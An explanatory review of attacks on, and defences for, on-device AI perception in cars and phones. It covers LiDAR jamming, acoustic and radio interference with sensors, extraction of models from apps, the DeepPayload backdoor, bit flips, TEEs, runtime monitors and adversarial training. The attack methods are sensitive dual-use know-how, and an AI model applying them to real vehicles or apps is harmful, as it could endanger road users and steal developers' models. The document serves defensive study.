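According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), successfully flooding a lidar sensor produces points that are close to random noise, and nothing in the points alone distinguishes false returns from real ones. A defence therefore needs either the receiver's raw signal or another sensor.

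In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) use the second option to protect a vehicle's estimate of its own position. A car can find its position by matching LiDAR points from one moment to the next, so false points can make it seem to have moved. If the LiDAR indicates a jump of two metres to the side within a tenth of a second, but the motion sensors register no such acceleration, one of them must be wrong. The team reports that this comparison detects the attack accurately and limits the position error.

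### Light, radio waves and sound

A bright light aimed at a camera can blind it much as a low sun does. This takes much less skill than designing a pattern to fool the model, but the white patch in the image is easy to notice. A strong radio signal can also induce small voltages in a camera's cables and circuits. If this happens before the camera converts its sensor signal into numbers, the false voltage becomes part of the image, and no later check of the file can remove it. Metal shielding and short cables reduce these voltages.

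LiDAR circuits are vulnerable to the same kind of interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic signals that make a LiDAR malfunction by interfering with its laser receiver, beam-steering parts and internal monitoring sensors. These LiDARs had passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests, but such tests generally check whether a device tolerates ordinary interference, not signals chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

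Sound can disturb the tiny moving structures in a phone's motion sensors. Each structure behaves like a weight on a spring and vibrates most strongly at its natural frequency. A loud tone at that frequency can move it even when the phone is still.

Sampling can turn this fast vibration into apparent slow movement. Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings per second and its structure vibrates 101 times per second. Each reading then falls slightly later in the vibration's cycle, so the readings trace a wave that repeats once per second and may resemble a gentle rocking motion. A filter ahead of the converter can remove the vibration before sampling. Varying the time between readings also helps, because the false signal then looks like noise. The attack depends on the exact sensor, its housing and the distance, so one that works on a bare sensor in a laboratory may not work on a phone in a pocket.

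### Copying a model out of an app

An attacker may only have to download a phone app to get the AI model inside it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2025. One study it covers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking the files directly from the app packages worked for about 49% of all models, or 34% if identical copies are counted only once. More sophisticated methods, such as reading a phone's memory while the model runs, worked in test setups but often failed on real apps.

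An attacker can use a stolen model without understanding its file. DeMistify, a tool described in the same review, finds the parts of an app that prepare the input and run the model, then calls them from a script. If the developer has encrypted the model, the app's own code decrypts it. The tool could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 83%.

A thief can also copy the model by sending it many inputs and training a new model on its answers. The copy is only approximate, but the thief avoids the cost of collecting labelled data, and encrypting the model file does not prevent the attack. Limiting the number of queries can help when the model runs on a server, but an attacker who owns the phone it runs on can remove the limit from the software.

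A stolen model can also expose personal data. The review describes an attack on models that recognise people's activities from motion data. The attack compared patterns of activity to identify which user a sample came from, with up to 92% accuracy. In that experiment, the models were trained jointly and the attacker was the server, so the figure doesn't apply directly to someone who copies a single finished model.

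### What does full knowledge give an attacker?

With a complete copy, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the model's error. The simplest attack changes the whole image in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the image, L is the model's error on the correct answer, and ε is the size of the change. The derivative ∂L/∂x is positive for a pixel if brightening it increases the error. The formula therefore brightens those pixels and darkens the ones where the derivative is negative.

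An attacker who has the model can get all the derivatives from one calculation. Without it, the attacker could estimate them by changing one input value at a time and watching the output. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so each step would take about 150,000 queries.

Apps usually contain a version of the model that can produce answers but can't calculate these derivatives. REOM, another tool in the review, converts it into a version that can. It worked on 93% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks that used full knowledge of the model then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that didn't.

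Attackers without the model can exceed the 10% figure. In another study from the review, researchers trained substitute models on the answers of ten real apps and reached an average success rate of 67%. Keeping a model secret can slow an attacker down, but developers shouldn't rely on it to make the model's answers safe.

One copied model can also endanger every device that runs it, because an attacker can refine a misleading pattern on one phone, or on a part from a scrapped car, and then use it on others. A pattern that works in digital tests may still fail against a car that drives past a sign and stores what it detected.

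### Altering the model on the device

An attacker can alter a stored model by flipping a single bit. In an 8-bit weight that allows values from −128 to 127, flipping the sign bit turns 3 into −125. One such change may have no visible effect, but an attacker who knows which weights matter can target those.

DeepPayload, an attack covered by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, adds a hidden function to a model without retraining it. It attaches a small network that replaces the model's answer when it detects a trigger. Ordinary images still pass through the original weights, so accuracy hardly changes. The attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. As with the backdoors described earlier, the altered model can pass a test on ordinary images, but here the training data and the developer's own copy of the model are clean.

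An attacker can alter the code that prepares the model's input without changing the model itself, so a check that covers only the model file would miss the attack. Changing the image size or a colour setting can have much the same effect as a bad update to the image signal processor. In the review, this approach succeeded in 82% of 320 apps.

Some attacks drain the battery. Many AI chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an attacker can make the chip do more work by reducing the number of zeros inside the network. In one study, battery use rose by 14% to 21% while accuracy stayed the same. In a hot phone, the extra work could also slow the processor and make it miss deadlines.

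In most of these cases, the attacker still has to get the altered software onto someone else's device, for example through an unofficial app store. The success rates measure whether the alteration works and don't include the chance that anyone installs it.

### Secure boot and encryption

Secure boot checks software when the device starts. A small program that nobody can change after manufacture verifies the digital signature of the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after it. If the model is part of the signed software, changing a weight invalidates the signature, and the device can refuse to load the model.

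Secure boot protects against changes to storage, but not against every later change in memory. It also accepts faulty software if the manufacturer has signed it. Sen and Dasgupta add that manufacturers have to supply and protect the keys across many kinds of hardware. If a signing key leaks, an attacker can produce software that passes the check.

Encryption protects the model file while the device isn't using it. To run the model, the device must use the key to decrypt the weights, perhaps only a part at a time, and an attacker who controls the operating system may read them then. Encryption would stop someone who only unpacks the app, but not a tool such as DeMistify.

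### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of the processor whose memory the ordinary operating system can't read. A TEE can store the decryption key and decrypt the model internally, so even someone who controls the rest of the phone doesn't get the weights.

The main drawback is slower processing. A TEE often has little memory and can't use the phone's graphics or AI chip, because those belong to the ordinary part of the system. Many designs therefore put only the model's most sensitive layers inside the TEE. The device then has to pass data between the two areas, which adds delay and uses energy.

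Other designs let the fast chip work on disguised numbers. Suppose a weight is 0.3 and the TEE multiplies it by a secret number, 7. The fast chip receives 2.1, multiplies it by an input of 10 and returns 21. The TEE divides by 7 and gets the correct result, 3. ShadowNet, one of the designs in the review, works on the same principle but uses a more complex transformation, because a single multiplier would be easy to guess.

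Splitting a model can leave clues outside the protected area, called the trusted execution environment (TEE). Developers often make only slight changes to a public model, so an attacker can use the public version to estimate the hidden layers. With a newer approach, TEESlice, developers choose the split before training and keep everything learned from private data inside the TEE.

Isolation also has physical limits. The time a calculation takes can reveal what the chip is doing. In one experiment from the review, timings from a phone's graphics chip revealed a network's structure with at least 97% accuracy, though the structure doesn't include the weights. Some TEEs also leave data unencrypted in the main memory chips, where an attacker who has the device may be able to read it. Encrypting that memory prevents this but adds work to every access.

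None of these measures stops a misleading input. A car can verify every signature and run its detector inside a TEE, yet still be fooled by a sticker or fail to detect a pedestrian when an attacker fires laser pulses at its sensors. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence against adversarial examples among the 44 defence papers they selected, although six of their 17 attack papers dealt with them. This is partly because their search terms favoured work on protecting models on devices. Other researchers have developed defences, such as training on altered images, but secure hardware doesn't provide these automatically.

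### Does a worn sensor make an attack easier?

Physical arguments, though not measurements, give good reason to expect that sensor aging sometimes makes attacks easier. To fool a LiDAR, the attacker's light has to be stronger than the real echo. If the laser has lost 20% of its power, its echoes are 20% weaker, so an attacker's pulse of unchanged strength is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong relative to the echo as it was before.

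Dirt on the LiDAR's window has a similar effect. If the window lets through 80% of the light, the LiDAR's own pulse crosses it twice and keeps 0.8² = 64% of its strength, while the attacker's pulse crosses once and keeps 80%. The attacker's pulse again gains a factor of 0.80/0.64 = 1.25 relative to the LiDAR's own. A less sensitive receiver gives the attacker no advantage, because it weakens both signals equally.

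Wear could also weaken the defences. The check by Nonaka and colleagues works only if the receiver responds in proportion to the light and isn't saturated. Suppose the LiDAR sends pulses with strengths of 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.67, but an ageing receiver records the stronger one as 4.5. The measured ratio is then 1.5, and the LiDAR may reject its own echo. The manufacturer could allow a larger error, but the LiDAR would then accept more false pairs.

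The comparison with motion sensors has the same problem. A bias of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre in ten seconds, and a bias five times as large produces 2.5 metres. If the car tolerates the larger error to avoid false alarms, an attacker can shift its estimated position by up to 2.5 metres without triggering an alarm.

A hazy camera could help an attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car. Suppose the attack has an 0.8 probability of working each time the car could detect the sign, independently of the other times. If the car has ten chances, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%. If haze prevents the car from reading the sign until it is closer, leaving only five chances, the probability rises to 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

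But wear can also make an attack harder. Haze blurs a printed pattern as well as the sign beneath it, and a pattern designed on clear images may stop working. The effect probably depends on the attack, so any fixed safety margin for old sensors would be a guess.

To settle whether sensor wear makes an attack more or less effective, researchers could test the same device with a new and a worn sensor, each with and without an attack. Suppose a detector finds 98% of signs with a new camera, 90% with a worn one and 80% with a new one under attack. If the two losses added up, it would find 72% with a worn camera under attack. A result of 40% would mean that wear made the attack much more effective, and a result of 85% would mean that wear made it less effective.

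Attackers can also time an attack to coincide with a natural sensor failure. If low sun blinds a camera 1% of the time and a LiDAR independently fails 1% of the time, both are out 0.01% of the time. An attacker who waits for low sun before flooding the LiDAR can disable both sensors at once whenever the attack works. Tests that combine only naturally related faults, as FADE (Tian et al.) mostly does, don't cover this case.

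### Can an attack pass for a fault?

Several attacks affect sensor data in much the same way as wear or weather. A LiDAR flooded with light returns scattered points, as a failing receiver might. A laser aimed at a camera can look like glare, and a translucent sticker on the lens can look like dirt. In the backdoor attack described earlier, real mud is itself the trigger.

Interference with a LiDAR's monitoring sensors may be even harder to recognise. If a false signal makes the internal temperature appear too high, the LiDAR could shut down to prevent damage and record overheating as the cause. A mechanic who trusted that record would look for a broken cooler instead of signs of an attack.

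Repairs can make an attack look like sensor wear. If a workshop replaces a LiDAR after an attack and the new one works, the replacement seems to have solved the problem, even though the real reason is that the attacker has left. The manufacturer then records one more worn sensor, which makes its estimate of how fast that LiDAR model ages slightly less accurate. An investigator would have a better chance of telling an attack from wear if the car kept the receiver's raw signal from the moment of failure, but a car that stores only the processed points may have discarded the evidence.

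## How can a device notice that its sensor or model is failing?

A runtime monitor checks during use whether a sensor or model is still reliable. Phones and cars rarely have the correct answers to compare with the model's output, so a monitor usually can't measure accuracy and has to rely on indirect signs of failure. These signs may appear in the sensor's data, in the model's output, in a long series of inputs, or across many devices. Tesla's degradation detection, for example, uses the sensor's data.

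### Checking the sensor

The simplest monitors compare a reading with a known value. For example, a phone can check its gyroscope while lying still. Many accelerometers also have a built-in self-test, in which the chip applies a small electric force to the moving structure and checks the response. If the reading should change by 1.0 m/s² but changes by only 0.7, the sensor has lost 30% of its sensitivity.

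A camera can store a defect map, which lists its bad pixels so that the ISP replaces their values regardless of what the neighbouring pixels record. This avoids the earlier problem of two hot pixels hiding each other. The factory can make the first map, but hot pixels accumulate, so the device has to update it. A phone can find new ones by taking a dark picture while it lies on its camera, but a car camera usually has to find them in ordinary frames.

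In ordinary frames, a healthy pixel is the brightest in its group of nine neighbouring pixels of the same colour about one time in nine. The chance of this happening in ten unrelated scenes in a row is 1/9¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion, so a 12-megapixel camera would almost never list a healthy pixel by mistake. But if the car is parked facing a distant street lamp, all ten frames show the same scene, and the map may list the healthy pixel that the lamp's light falls on.

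Covered lenses need a different check. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, designed one for surveillance cameras. It calculates the average brightness μ of each frame, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the average difference g between neighbouring pixels, which falls when something hides the detail. It compares both with their averages over the last 12 clean frames, μ_ref and g_ref. In the main test, a frame counted as covered only if

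g < 0.45 × g_ref and 20 < |μ − μ_ref| ≤ 45

and μ was between 60 and 120. Suppose a cloth reduces g from 10 to 3 and μ from 110 to 75. Both conditions hold, so the monitor raises an alarm unless a further check attributes the change to lighting. Frames that trigger an alarm never enter the reference. Otherwise, after 12 covered frames, the monitor would treat the cloth as normal.

On public recordings from two surveillance cameras, the monitor detected 66.7% of the lens coverings it was designed to detect, but only 1.6% of events outside that scope. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of recordings without tampering. With so few hours, the true rate could still be as high as 0.33 false alarms per hour, or about eight a day (95% confidence, using the rule of thumb of 3 divided by the hours observed).

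This design would miss most ageing. If haze builds up over years, each frame is almost as clear as the last, so the monitor classifies it as clean and the reference slowly becomes hazy too. The design would also need changes for a car, because driving out of a wood onto an open road reduces the detail in the image even when the lens is clean.

A trained classifier can recognise more kinds of fault. The classifier by Wan and colleagues is about 97% accurate and can report several faults in one image. The fusion software can then rely less on that camera or request cleaning. Beránek and colleagues found that networks that label every pixel as clean or dirty performed better than classifiers that give one answer for each square tile of the image. Locating the dirt exactly also helps with the problem of empty output, because the car can treat the dirty area as unknown instead of empty.

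### Checking sensor calibration

A camera that has turned by half a degree still takes sharp pictures, so none of these checks would detect the problem. A car with LiDAR can instead project the LiDAR points onto the camera image and check whether they land on the right objects.

Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, trained a network to answer only whether the two sensors are aligned, which takes less computation than estimating a new calibration. One part of the network turns the image into a grid of features, and another does the same for the projected LiDAR points. If D is the distance between the two sets of features at one position, the training penalty there is

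D² for aligned sensors, and max(0, 4 − D)² for misaligned ones

A distance of 1 between the sensors' features gives a training loss of 1 if the sensors are aligned and 9 if they aren't. Training makes the features similar for aligned sensors and different for misaligned ones, and a small classifier then uses them to decide whether the sensors are aligned.

The team added artificial errors to KITTI recordings. The network detected 98% of the misaligned cases and raised no false alarms, taking 26.5 milliseconds per check on a data-centre graphics card. But the aligned cases had rotation errors of at most 0.1 degrees, and the cases misaligned by rotation were off by at least 0.5 degrees. The test therefore doesn't cover rotations between 0.1 and 0.5 degrees, though a rotation of 0.4 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres away by 0.7 metres.

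Errors inside the camera, such as a change in focal length, were harder to detect, with 88% to 93% found. They can also make automatic recalibration inaccurate. Software that can adjust only a camera's position and angle may compensate for a changed focal length by recording a turn that never happened.

Comparing two sensors also doesn't show which one has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) instead checks a LiDAR against the car's own movement. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and walls should appear to move straight backwards. If the LiDAR has turned by one degree, they also appear to drift sideways, by about 17 centimetres for every 10 metres driven. This check needs no second sensor, but it would miss a LiDAR that had slid sideways without turning, because that causes no drift.

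Once a car has detected a misalignment, it can estimate a new calibration while driving, but a bad estimate could make the calibration worse. *CalibSwitch* (2026) therefore keeps each new estimate separate from the calibration in use. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) tested corrections that take effect only when the software's confidence is high enough. The tests used simulated drift, and an attempt to extend the method to tracking the vehicle's position gave a negative result.

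### Checking the model's output

The check that needs the least computation is the model's own confidence. *Nazar* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considered eight ways to detect unfamiliar inputs on phones. It rejected three that need example images of the expected problems, two that need a second model, and one that needs calculations some compressed models can't perform. The remaining two were a statistical test, described below, and a simple threshold, which flags an image if the model's confidence, measured as its highest class probability, is below a value such as 0.9.

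The threshold's best F1-score was 0.73 in a test where half the images had simulated damage. This is a weak result, because flagging every image would score about 0.67 (with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1). The threshold also misses every image on which the model is confidently wrong. The researchers accepted this because they planned to combine results from many phones.

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input is from the training data, which the softmax formula doesn't do. One simple version uses the numbers inside the network, called features:

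d² = (x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + …

Here x₁ is the first feature of the new image, and μ₁ and σ₁ are that feature's average and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose one feature is normally 5 ± 1 and another 2 ± 0.5, and a smeared image gives 8 and 3.5. Each is three standard deviations from normal, so d = √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2. The model's confidence could still be 0.99. But d can also be high for something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a pedestrian in an unusual coat, and low if the smear hardly changes the features.

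A device can also run two models and compare their answers. Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of frames, their average error rate is at least 10%. The device can calculate this minimum without labels. Agreement proves much less, because both models may report an empty road if mud covers the lens. A second model also takes time and energy that a hot phone may not be able to spare.

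### Comparing recent inputs with a reference set

A single frame may be unusual by chance, so some monitors compare a whole batch of recent values with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for any number the device can record, such as brightness, sharpness or confidence. Let F(x) be the share of values that are at most x. The test finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

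With n reference values and m new ones, a gap larger than about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)) would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

If 10 of 100 reference frames had a confidence of 0.7 or less, compared with 35 of the last 100 frames, and this is where the two cumulative distributions differ most, then D = 0.25. The limit is 1.36 × √(200/10,000) ≈ 0.19, so the monitor reports a change. With only 20 new frames, the limit would rise to 0.33 and the same gap would not trigger an alarm. With 10,000 frames in each set, the limit would fall to 0.02, so even a tiny, harmless change would trigger one. The formula also assumes independent values, but 100 frames from one street provide far less information than 100 independent frames.

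When Hao and colleagues applied the test to confidence scores, it slightly outperformed the simple threshold on batches of more than four images. They still chose the threshold because a phone that uses the model only occasionally may take a long time to fill a batch.

The reference set determines which changes the test can detect. If haze reduces sharpness by 0.5% a month, a comparison with last month's images will probably miss it, while a comparison with images taken at the factory would show a loss of about 17% after three years. But comparing with the factory images would also trigger alarms at the first snowfall. A device could use both references and compare winter images with those from earlier winters.

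Even a correct alarm does not show what has changed or whether the change matters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, makes this point about drift, a change in the data over time. For example, a phone's pictures may become darker in winter without the model becoming less accurate.

### Finding a shared cause across many phones

If thousands of phones run the same model, their combined alarms can reveal a cause that no single phone could identify. Nazar uses this idea. After each use of the model, a phone sends a central log a short record of the time, place, device and whether the model's confidence was low, and Nazar adds the weather. Phones also upload 1% of their images by default, which reduces users' privacy.

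The researchers explain the method with a small log from an app that identifies animals.

| Weather | City | Low confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Helsinki | No |
| Clear | New York | No |
| Clear | New York | Yes |
| Snow | New York | Yes |
| Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

Nazar ranks possible causes by their risk ratio, which is the alarm rate with the condition divided by the alarm rate without it. The ratio is (2/2)/(1/3) = 3 for snow and (2/3)/(1/2) ≈ 1.3 for New York. Nazar also checks combinations such as "snow in New York", but merges them into a broader cause if the broader cause ranks higher.

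Next, Nazar tests whether the lower-ranked causes explain any alarms that snow doesn't. It changes the alarm value of the snowy entries to "no" and recalculates. New York now has one alarm in three entries, below the required share of 51%, so Nazar drops New York and keeps only snow as a cause.

In seven of eight test scenarios, Nazar grouped the images exactly by their true cause. In the eighth, which had snow alone, it scored 0.87 out of 1. Nazar then adapts the model separately for each cause, which raised accuracy on street images by 15% on average. However, the tests used artificial weather, and the log recorded the weather, so the true cause was always among the candidates.

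For a worn lens, the true cause could easily be missing from the log. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty lens from one manufacturer. If the log doesn't record who made each lens, Nazar may attribute the fault to a phone model or a city instead. To detect ageing, Nazar would need a log that records each device's age and camera module. The 51% rule could also cause Nazar to miss ageing. If 30% of images from old phones trigger alarms, compared with 10% from new ones, the risk ratio is 3, but Nazar would discard phone age as a cause because 30% is below 51%.

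Hao and colleagues presented Nazar at ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference, in 2025. Later research has looked more closely at changes that reach devices at different times, as ageing does. *DriftGuard* (2026) simulates sudden and gradual changes in federated learning and includes two rules for when to retrain, one based on the average accuracy of all devices and the other on each device's own accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on 5 phones in 100, the average drops only to 88%, so with a threshold of 80%, the per-device rule would trigger retraining but the average rule would not. Both rules need labels, which most phones lack.

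### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor is highly accurate. Suppose a monitor detects 97% of faulty frames and correctly passes 97% of healthy ones. If it checks 100,000 frames, of which 100 are faulty, it raises 97 true alarms and 0.03 × 99,900 = 2,997 false ones, so about 3% of its 3,094 alarms are true.

One remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If the frames were independent, each alarm would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.97/0.03 ≈ 32. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, three alarms would give

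(1/999) × (0.97/0.03)³ ≈ 34

or a probability of about 97%.

But successive frames are not independent. If a shadow causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another a thirtieth of a second later. The table shows how this affects the three-alarm rule. The last two rows assume that three alarms in a row occur in 95% of cases with a real fault.

| Chance that a false alarm repeats in the next frame | Share of triple alarms that are true |
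|---|---|
| 3% (independent frames) | 97% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 4% |

If a false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, waiting for three frames helps little. The monitor could instead check every five seconds, by which time the shadow may have gone, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 139 metres in the 10 seconds between the first and third checks. That delay is far too long if the camera has just gone blind. For a lens that has been getting hazier for years, the car could even spread the three checks over three different days.

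Even the 97% figure overstates how reliable the driver's warnings would be, because it counts frames rather than events. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames. If one 3.6-second fault accounts for all 108 faulty frames, the driver should get one warning. If false alarms are independent from frame to frame, the same hour would also produce 108,000 × 0.03³ ≈ 3 false triple alarms, so about three of the driver's four warnings would be false.

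The three-alarm rule can also hide real faults. One check in the monitor by Ma, Yan and Wu tests for a sudden jump in brightness between two frames. If the view changes once and then stays stable, the next pair of frames shows no jump, so waiting for several jumps in a row would miss the event.

Test results also need correcting for how rare faults are. The calibration check by Tahiraj and colleagues raised no false alarms, but half of its test cases were misaligned. The test drive had 4,541 frames, so by the rule of thumb above, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 0.07% (3/4,541). At that rate, if one frame in 1,000 is misaligned in real use, about four in ten alarms could be false.

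Combining different monitors can help more than repeating one, if they make different mistakes. *FMMO* (2026) combines checks on inputs, confidence and the features that influence the model's answers, because each is inadequate alone. It raises an alert if any check detects a problem, which finds more faults but also adds false alarms. Under this rule, three independent monitors that each have a 3% false-alarm rate would have a combined rate of 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9%. Requiring all three to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but would miss any fault that only one of them can detect.

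### When the monitor itself ages

A monitor's parts also wear out. Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Aging Impacts in Digital Sensors via Run-Time Calibration*, studied small circuits that check whether a chip is operating at a safe voltage and temperature. Attackers can cause errors in a chip by pushing either one outside its normal range.

The circuit sends a signal through a chain of switching elements and records the position it reaches in one clock cycle. Heat or low voltage slows the signal, so it reaches a lower position. In the simulated design, the normal position was 22, and the circuit raised an alarm below 17 or above 27.

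Ageing also slows the signal. At 1.2 volts and 90 °C, a new circuit read 18.5, but after six months of simulated use it read 16.5, which triggered a false alarm. At 1.3 volts and 40 °C, the reading fell from 28 to 26.5, so the aged circuit failed to raise an alarm when it should have.

| Simulated age | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 21.9% | 15.0% |
| 7 years | 36.9% | 22.9% |

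These rates cover temperatures from −10 to 130 °C and voltages from 0.75 to 1.4 volts. A phone that stays near the middle of these ranges would presumably have fewer false alarms.

Anik and colleagues added a second, identical circuit that runs for only eight clock cycles a month and therefore hardly ages. The chip measures the difference between the two circuits and adds it to the main circuit's readings. In the example above, the difference is 18.5 − 16.5 = 2, and adding it removes the false alarm. Adding 2 to 26.5 gives 28.5, so the chip also raises the alarm it had missed. Over seven simulated years, the correction reduced the average rate of false alarms from 27.5% to 4.4% and that of missed alarms from 17.8% to 5.2%. A version that also used earlier readings reduced missed alarms to 2.8% but gave slightly more false alarms.

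The same method would work less well for a camera, because a spare camera on a car ages in heat and sunlight even when it is off.

### Ageing, new surroundings or attack?

After an alarm, several clues can help identify the cause.

| Clue | Ageing | New surroundings | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts until repair and often gets worse | Ends when the device leaves | Often ends when the attacker leaves |
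| Place in the image | Hot pixels and scratches stay in the same place | Usually moves with the scene | A sticker on the lens stays, a pattern on a sign moves |
| Other sensors | Disagree if only one has aged | May degrade together, as in fog | Disagree if the attacker targets only one |
| Other devices | Older devices of the same model, at different times | Most devices in the same area | A few devices near the attacker, or every device with a poisoned model |

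A mark that stays in the same place in the image while the camera moves is among the easiest signs of a lens problem to check for. When a car turns by 10 degrees, an object in the middle of an image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees moves by about 290 pixels, while a scratch on the lens doesn't move. A device can use this to tell a mark on the lens from an object in the scene, but not to tell wear from a sticker.

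Comparing the two circuits on a chip distinguishes ageing from an attack more clearly. An attack on the voltage affects both circuits, while ageing mostly affects the main one, which is always on. If both read 16, the chip is too hot or its voltage is too low. If the main circuit reads 20 and the spare reads 22, the main one has aged.

The speed of a change also helps distinguish an attack from ageing, which is usually gradual. The chip design raises a separate error signal when two successive readings differ too much. If seven readings are 22 and an attack pushes the eighth down to 6, the average is 20, well within the normal range, but the jump of 16 triggers the error signal. However, some natural faults are just as sudden, such as a stone cracking a lens, and an attacker can shift a false signal a little each day so that it looks like drift.

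Patterns across a fleet can also be ambiguous. If every phone of one model gets worse overnight, a software update is the likely cause, but the update could contain a mistake or a backdoor. If cars sold in the same month get worse together over several years, the cause may be their age or a harsh climate they all shared. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* separates automatic detection from the later investigation, in which people examine logs and individual groups of data to find the cause.

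When attacks are rare, even a good clue may leave an attack unlikely. Suppose dirt causes 99 of every 100 blocked lenses and stickers cause one, and a sharp edge is visible with 80% of stickers but only 5% of dirt. When a camera detects a blockage with a sharp edge, the odds of a sticker are (1 × 0.80) to (99 × 0.05), or a probability of about 14%. A car that reported an attack whenever it detected a sharp edge would be wrong about six times out of seven.

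## How can a model be hardened before release and repaired afterwards?

A car that detects a fault has to respond, often without being able to determine whether dirt, age or an attacker caused it. Before release, developers can train the model to tolerate faults. After release, they can correct the sensor's data, change the model or send a new one. The device also needs a safe way to keep operating until the repair works.

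### Training on simulated faults

The simplest preparation is to damage some of the training images and keep their labels. A pedestrian behind simulated haze is still labelled as a pedestrian, so the model learns to use details that remain visible through haze. This adds no work on the device, but training takes longer. If half of each batch is damaged images, the model needs twice as many batches to train on the same number of clean ones.

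Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues used an image generator to add realistic weather to driving pictures, and they report that training on such pictures can make detectors significantly more robust (*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, 2025). *DriveFlow* (2025) edits the background of images while preserving the labelled objects. It helped a detector trained on recordings without rain perform better in rain and at night.

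Developers can also leave the detector unchanged and train small correction modules for it. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) puts these modules between the sensors' networks and the part that fuses their features. The modules have no effect at first, then learn which corrections improve detection by training on simulated faults. The table shows car detection scores, out of 100, for a detector called Focals Conv-F on KITTI.

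| Condition | Original detector | With camera and LiDAR modules |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Average of 20 faults | 73.7 | 77.0 |

The average score rose much less than the scores for bad weather, because the detector already tolerated most of the other faults. A version with only the camera module did slightly worse than the original under some kinds of noise. With random errors in the LiDAR distances, for example, it scored 79.9, compared with 81.5 for the original. The modules also add some computation on the device. Each result comes from a single training run.

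Gains may not carry over fully to faults that the developer didn't simulate. Thai and colleagues trained on the three milder severity levels and tested on all five, so their averages include stronger damage than the modules had trained on, but all of it was simulated. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) compared a network trained on deliberately harmful noise with its own repair method, described below, on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of simulated damage. The noise-trained network beat the repair method only on noise, the kind of damage it had trained on. A developer can check whether gains carry over by leaving one fault out of training and then testing on it.

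The chip that runs the model can develop faults too. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI* (Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues, 2021) describes training that takes a chip's known defects into account. This takes a lot of computation if every faulty chip needs its own retraining. Another method, which takes less computation, limits the values inside the network. For example, if a value normally stays between 0 and 6 and a flipped bit turns it into 900, the chip replaces it with a value inside the normal range.

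### Training with one sensor switched off

A network that fuses sensor data may fail if one sensor stops, even when the others supply enough information. In the earlier example, the distance estimate was weighted 20% to the camera and 80% to the radar. If the radar stops and the software replaces its reading with zero, a car 50 metres ahead appears to be 0.2 × 50 = 10 metres away.

Developers can prepare a network for sensor failure by switching off a randomly chosen sensor in some training examples. The network then learns, for example, to rely on the camera alone when the radar is missing. This takes more training and may reduce accuracy when every sensor works, because the network has to handle several combinations of sensors with the same weights. The network also can't recover information that only the missing sensor could supply.

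This method protects against a missing sensor but may not protect against one that sends wrong data. If glare pushes the camera's estimate from 50 to 80 metres, the network still receives a plausible number, and nothing marks the camera as switched off. Thai and colleagues designed their modules for sensors that still send data, but of poor quality.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of

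max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with |δ| ≤ ε

where x is an image, y its label, L the model's error and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. For each image, the training program first searches for the change that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If the search takes ten steps, each image needs about 11 times the usual computation. The finished model is no slower.

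Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a model can recognise 95% of stop signs by their outline alone, and 99% if it also uses thousands of faint pixel patterns. An attacker can reverse the faint patterns without visibly changing the sign, so adversarial training teaches the model to ignore them. The model then resists the attack but recognises only 95% of unaltered signs.

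The protection applies mainly to the kind of change used in training. If ε is 4 brightness levels, the model has trained against faint changes to the whole image. A sticker changes a few pixels by 100 levels or more, so developers have to include stickers in training separately. They also have to include images from blurred or tilted lenses, which change the picture in other ways.

### What does a certificate guarantee?

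Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the copies gives that answer, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

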